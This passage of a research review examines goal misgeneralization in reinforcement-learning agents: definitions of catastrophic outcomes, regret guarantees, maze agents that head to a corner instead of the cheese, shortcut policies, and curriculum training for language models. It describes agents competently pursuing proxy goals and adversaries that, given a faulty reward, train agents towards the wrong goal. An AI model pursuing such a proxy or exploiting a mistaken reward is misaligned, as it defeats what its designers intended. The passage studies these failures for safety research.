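Marklund and colleagues objected in November 2026 that regret does not measure how bad a result is. They also reject comparisons with the worst possible result, because that is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve. They are concerned with an agent that does damage as a by-product of pursuing something else, like people who cut down a rainforest without wishing to harm the animals in it.

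Their definition combines a baseline value and an orthogonal value. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected return of the simplest course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences, where "simplest" means describable by the shortest computer program.

For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

performance ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

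A robot that knocks over a vase ends up just below the baseline, so its η is very small. When η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the starting situation better than an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. Reward is highest near one square that the designer likes and lowest near another that the designer dislikes. People have already brought the state of the world close to the liked square, and without an agent, they keep moving it closer. The starting position is worth about 4.1 and the expected progress another 3.7, so the baseline is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because events unrelated to the designer's preferences are as likely to put the world near the disliked square as near the liked one. An agent that brought the value down to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

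A drop on a grid is hard to picture as a catastrophe, so they add an example from the building game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time making a city. One of the simplest descriptions of a world fills every cell with a random type of block. That world would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks, and the player's work would be gone. It would still be far better than the worst case, which might be a city of giant spiders for a designer who has a phobia of them.

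Marklund and colleagues apply this standard to earlier work on goal misgeneralization. They note that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward but doesn't specify how low. Shah and colleagues also give no formal reference value, although they show the score of a random policy in two of their examples. Marklund and colleagues consider random actions an unreliable baseline, because such actions do almost no harm in some environments and a great deal in others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is relative to the optimum and so open to the general objection.

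A small enough limit on regret does answer that objection, as long as the training reward captures everything the designer cares about. If regret is at most ε, the agent's return is at least the best possible return minus ε, so the agent does no worse than the baseline whenever ε is smaller than the gap between the best possible return and the baseline. On the 48-by-48 grid, the best possible return is roughly 8.2, which an agent would get by always moving straight towards the favoured square. The gap is about 0.4, so a regret of up to 0.4 is safe by this standard. With a regret of 1, the return could be as low as 7.2, which is below the baseline but only about 0.08-catastrophic.

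The limit is therefore informative only to someone who knows how the tolerance compares with the baseline. How strict a tolerance of 0.01 is depends on the scale of the returns. Suppose the worst possible outcome on a similar grid were −1,000, and a researcher rescaled all returns to lie between 0 and 1. A tolerance of 0.01 would equal about 10 of the original units, more than the drop from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In the mouse's maze, by contrast, the baseline is 0 and no return can be lower, so the 2025 experiments could not have produced a detrimental result by this definition.

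Marklund and colleagues' measure can also miss rare failures, because it averages over everything the designer is unsure about. Suppose an agent gets 8.2 in 99 levels out of 100 and reduces the value to 0 in the other. Its average is about 8.1, which is above the baseline. A limit of 0.4 on regret in every level would exclude this agent, since its regret in that level is 8.2. But if the agent instead has a 1% chance of reducing the value to 0 in each level, its regret is only about 0.08 in each, and it passes both tests.

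## What the vocabulary of goals does not show

Describing agents by their goals distinguishes a mouse that heads for the corner from one that is lost, which return and regret scores can't do. But a sceptic could object that the 2025 work changed little except the names, and that its main guarantee is an old result about performance.

### Theorem 2 without a proxy

Theorem 2 mentions a true goal, a proxy goal and a shift from training levels to deployment levels, but its proof uses only the true goal and the deployment levels. The proof would be the same if the proxy were "bump into as many walls as possible" instead of "reach the corner".

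Corollary 3 does not mention a proxy, even in its statement. It concerns policies that do well on every distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it a general result and say they are mainly interested in its implications for goal misgeneralization. Both results rule out a mouse that gets lost as well as one that goes to the corner, so a robustness researcher could have presented them as guarantees of competence.

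The objection also applies to part of Theorem 1. Suppose mazes with a long detour make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment, and the best possible return in each of them is more than C. A mouse that stands still in these mazes and acts optimally in all others loses at most α on average in training and more than β × C in deployment, the same limits as for the corner mouse. An agent with a good average return in training can therefore be incompetent in rare levels, just as it can have a wrong goal.

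The proxy adds only one thing to Theorem 1, which is that the failing policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and is therefore skilled at pursuing the wrong goal. If the theorem showed only that a mouse could fail by standing still, it would give no reason to worry about a mouse that runs to the corner.

The new terms have also been useful outside the proofs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues sorted mazes by whether the two goals conflict, which let them vary the share of distinguishing levels and count how often each adversary chose them. Sorting by difficulty, such as the length of the route to the cheese, might not separate these levels from the rest, because a maze with the cheese in the corner and one with the cheese elsewhere can have routes of the same length. The researchers also measured the proxy return, which showed that the failing mice had kept their skills.

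Both tools require someone to identify the proxy for the diagnosis, although the training methods work without this. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers had built the proxy in themselves. When an agent fails in a way that nobody planned, there may be no proxy reward to score it with, and a low return is again consistent with either mouse.

Even a high proxy return leaves some doubt about what the agent learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in training, but they say that goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcut rewards rather than shortcut policies. A mouse with a shortcut policy might move up or left whenever it can. In an open maze, it would reach the corner as reliably as a mouse that seeks the corner. The two would differ only in mazes where the route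 to the corner begins with a detour down or to the right. Random walls create some of these mazes, so high proxy returns are evidence against the simplest shortcut policies, though a more elaborate one would be harder to distinguish from a goal.

### Red crosses and blue diamonds

Calling the corner "the" proxy goal also suggests that an agent has one goal, which is either right or wrong. Brown and Young provide the best evidence on whether this is so. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular colour (red, blue or black) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring) in mazes of eight by eight squares, which they saw as images. Some agents trained on one object, and others on two in sequence. The study's 298 agents were the 108 described earlier and another 190 whose training mazes could also contain a worthless distracting object.

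Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, some with a new colour or shape, for 100 episodes per pair. The researchers fitted scores to these choices. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores determines the probability that the agent reaches one object rather than the other. The scores were about 90% accurate on the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, which is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was orderly enough to describe in terms of goals.

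The agents' behaviour is weaker evidence for a single goal, because their preferences were spread over several features. Among the 108 agents without distractors, shape usually influenced choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents could also keep preferences from earlier training. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

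Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all features start at 0 and change at the same rate, and the fixed level is 2:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
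| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent starts its second stage with a value of 1 for red, so the red cross is already worth 1. Training has to add only 1 more, which it divides equally between red and cross. The agent then values a blue diamond at 1 and a blue cross at 0.5. It would therefore choose the diamond more often, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching a cross.

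The full model lets the values of different features change at different rates. In the fitted model, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red, while training on a red diamond raises the value of red slightly more than that of diamonds. For 88% of object pairs, the model correctly predicted from an agent's training history alone which object the agent would reach more often. This fell to 79% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded. A version that used only the most recent training goal was right for 77% and 72% of pairs, respectively. The order of the training stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model.

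A researcher who tested the agent in the last row for a single proxy could easily get a misleading answer, because the agent would seem to pursue red things in one test and diamonds in another. More than one goal might satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires behaviour consistent with some other goal.

How a level is classified also depends on which proxy the researcher chooses. If the true goal is a red cross, a level that also contains a blue cross separates the true goal from "reach a cross" but not from "reach something red". Regret has an advantage here, because an adversary that searches for high regret can find levels where either proxy conflicts with the true goal, without a list of the agent's preferences.

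The scores also sometimes fail to distinguish an agent's goals from its skills. If an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, Brown and Young recorded a third choice, "no object", and fitted a score to that as well. On average, "no object" ranked above most of the objects. An agent would be recorded as choosing "no object" whether it ignored both objects or set out for the cross and got lost. Lack of interest is the likelier explanation in many cases, because every open square in these mazes was accessible and the agents had learned to navigate.

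The evidence comes from one type of network and one training algorithm, with a single random seed per agent. The mice in the 2025 experiments received a map in separate layers rather than an image, and networks that process images are known to favour shape. An agent trained on one object met that object in only 23 of the 276 pairs. Neither choice was wrong in the other 253, so the study is mostly about how preferences generalize and only partly about misgeneralization.

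### Planning to reach the impossible

The two kinds of failure can also have a common cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that plan by imagining a state, called a target, and then trying to reach it. Some targets are impossible. In one grid world, an agent can pick up a sword and a shield. Once it has the sword, it can no longer reach a state in which it holds only the shield, but its target generator may still propose that state. Other proposed targets are images that match no state of the world. In one experiment, about 5% of the proposed targets were of the first type and 3% of the second.

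Zhao's remedy is a separate network, the evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target g from its current state s:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. The estimate is 0 once the agent has reached the target and infinite if the episode ends without success. For an impossible target, repeated updates push the estimate up without limit, and the agent can reject the target. The evaluator has to practise on impossible targets as well as possible ones. Zhao therefore trains it partly on targets that the generator has just proposed and partly on states from other episodes.

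Zhao argues that this reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, because an agent must understand its own abilities to judge whether a target is reachable, and an agent that judges better is less likely to pursue a bad target. Over 20 training runs, agents with the evaluator misjudged fewer targets, chose impossible ones less often and did better on new tasks. However, Zhao did not sort the remaining failures into the two kinds, so the results fit the claim that one remedy reduces both but don't directly test it.

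The argument also uses a broad sense of goal misgeneralization. The corner mouse's target is an empty square that it can reach in 12 moves, so an accurate evaluator would approve it. The remedy would help only if walls sealed off the corner. Even so, Zhao's agents show that the two categories can overlap. An agent with the sword that spends an episode trying to return to holding only the shield has chosen a bad target because it misjudged its own abilities. An observer could reasonably put that failure in either category, or both.

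### A wrong reward in a rare maze

Theorem 2 guarantees good behaviour only as measured by the reward that the adversary uses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual cases. A designer who has not imagined a situation has probably not checked the reward there either.

In the earlier example of specification gaming, the designer's faulty program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. The table shows regret in the maze with the moved cheese, if reaching the cheese still ends the episode.

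| | Regret with the correct reward | Regret with the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Corner mouse | 0.986 | 0 |
| Mouse that fetches the cheese | 0 | 0.989 |

If the program wrongly rewards the corner instead of the cheese in 1% of training mazes, domain randomization does little to change a mouse that fetches the cheese, because the mouse loses only about 0.01 reward on average. An adversary that computes regret from the same program would keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learned to go to the corner. Minimax regret would then train the mouse to pursue a wrong goal through the same property that lets it correct one. The theorem would still be true, but its "true goal" would be the program's reward instead of the designer's intention.

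Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there. A simpler precaution would be for a person to inspect the levels the adversary chooses most often before the agent trains on them. In the example, the designer would find mazes in which a mouse that fetches the cheese has a regret close to 1, which should quickly reveal the mistake. Inspection would be harder when episodes are long or people disagree about what the agent ought to do.

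### Worlds made to order

The second assumption is that the agent can train in a distinguishing level once an adversary has found it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this realistic because developers can train agents in a very wide range of situations. They mention learned world models and environment generators such as Genie, in addition to ordinary simulators. Waymo's 2026 simulator for driverless cars is part of the same trend.

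A generator of this kind could let an adversary vary far more than the position of the cheese. But a generator that learns from recordings may reproduce their coincidences. If every recorded maze has cheese in the corner, the generator may rarely place it elsewhere unless someone asks. An adversary would then depend on rare mazes turning up by chance, as robust PLR does.

Generated worlds also make the first assumption harder to satisfy. An ordinary maze program stores the position of the cheese, so it can compute the reward exactly. A world made of generated images may have no such record, so another model would have to determine whether the mouse has reached the cheese. That model is likely to be least reliable in unusual scenes, which an adversary would search for. Errors in the generated world could also mislead the adversary. If a wall in a generated maze sometimes vanishes, a policy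 that exploits the fault may earn the best possible return, and an agent that goes around the wall would then have high regret.

### Asking a mentor

A curriculum can't help if no distinguishing level is available before deployment. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and tested it with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, acted as the mentor and chose the next action whenever the first agent asked for help.

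In the first experiments, the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take. The researchers tested five measures of uncertainty over 1,000 levels each, and with every measure the agent collected more coins than it did without help. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, which was the new feature.

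Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations, which worked better than the methods based on uncertainty. They also tested an agent that asked for help at random moments, as often on average as with the other methods. Asking at random clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and did about as well as the detector. Help at random moments often arrives before the mistake, which apparently mattered more than any signal the agent could give.

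To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs to decide when to ask, using the test levels for training, which would be impossible in practice. Both did much better than asking at random. The first took the screen as input. It asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal state as input. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where a coin often lay and the agent might otherwise have jumped over it.

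Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that their CoinRun agent's estimates of future reward were about the same with and without a visible coin. The evidence is indirect, since the program that makes these estimates might have had information about the coin but estimated well enough without using it.

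If the suggestion is right, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin, because it doesn't recognize the coin. Shah and colleagues' definition still applies, since it concerns behaviour, but whether the agent recognizes the coin affects the choice of remedy. An agent can't ask about a misplaced coin that it doesn't detect. Varying the coin's position during training makes detecting it useful, which it isn't when the coin is always at the end of the level.

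If an agent can ask for help, no one has to foresee the distinguishing levels, but the agent needs a mentor who knows the right action. In these experiments, the mentor had trained on the same kind of level where the first agent failed. In a real deployment, a human supervisor might be the mentor, but helping would take the supervisor's time, which the researchers did not include in the agent's reward.

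### Curricula for language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used ideas from curriculum research to train language models. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies learnability to mathematics questions. The method takes four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). Jakob Foerster, a co-author, also worked on the robot experiments behind the recommendation to use learnability instead of regret.

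Researchers use learnability because common training algorithms compare the reward for each answer with the average for that question. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Foster and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one small update can't exceed learnability multiplied by another factor.

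In five comparisons, the method raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points and matched ordinary training's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. These results measure capability. A wrong final answer could come from an arithmetic error or from a competent solution to a different question, and both count as failures. A right answer could also come from a model with the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' language model, for example, produced the needless question "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. If it had then given 8, a test that checked only the final answer would have missed the question.

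Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, use the word "regret" in a different sense. Their program chooses among sources of training data, such as coding or safety examples, and favours the source on which the model currently seems to do worst. Over T training steps, they define regret as

R = (sum over steps of the model's highest loss on any source) − T × (lowest achievable value of that highest loss)

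where loss measures how badly the model does. This compares the whole training run with the model that has the best worst case. It does not compare the model with the best possible result on each source, as regret does in a maze.

The underlying objective is therefore closer to Wald's maximin rule than to Savage's minimax regret. Suppose one source contains contradictory examples that keep its loss from falling below 2, while a second source has a loss of 1 that training could reduce to 0.1. The program would mostly choose the first source, where training can't improve the loss, much as a worst-case adversary chooses a sealed maze. A program that compared each source's loss with the lowest loss achievable on that source would choose the second. Zang and colleagues report better results on the worst source, which is again a measure of performance.

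Other projects generate new tasks with a second language model or a second copy of the same one. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces this method to robotics, where one agent earned a reward for proposing tasks that another could not solve. *GASP* (2026) lists applications in theorem proving, mathematics and coding, including a system that learns to insert bugs into software and repair them.

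In some coding tasks, the assumption about correct rewards is easy to satisfy. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the correct output. A second model predicts the output, and its reward is based on a comparison with the correct one, however unusual the proposal. But this reward covers only the prediction of a program's output, so it would not measure whether a model that writes software for people is pursuing what they wanted.

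None of these papers on language models appears to score a model on a proxy goal. Researchers could run a test like the one for the mice by training a model on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer is the longest 99% of the time. They would then count how often the model chose the longest answer on questions where the longest answer is wrong.

Learnability might well perform poorly in such a test, for the same reason as with the corner mouse. A model that always chose the longest answer would fail all eight attempts at each unusual question, so each of those questions would have a learnability of 0.
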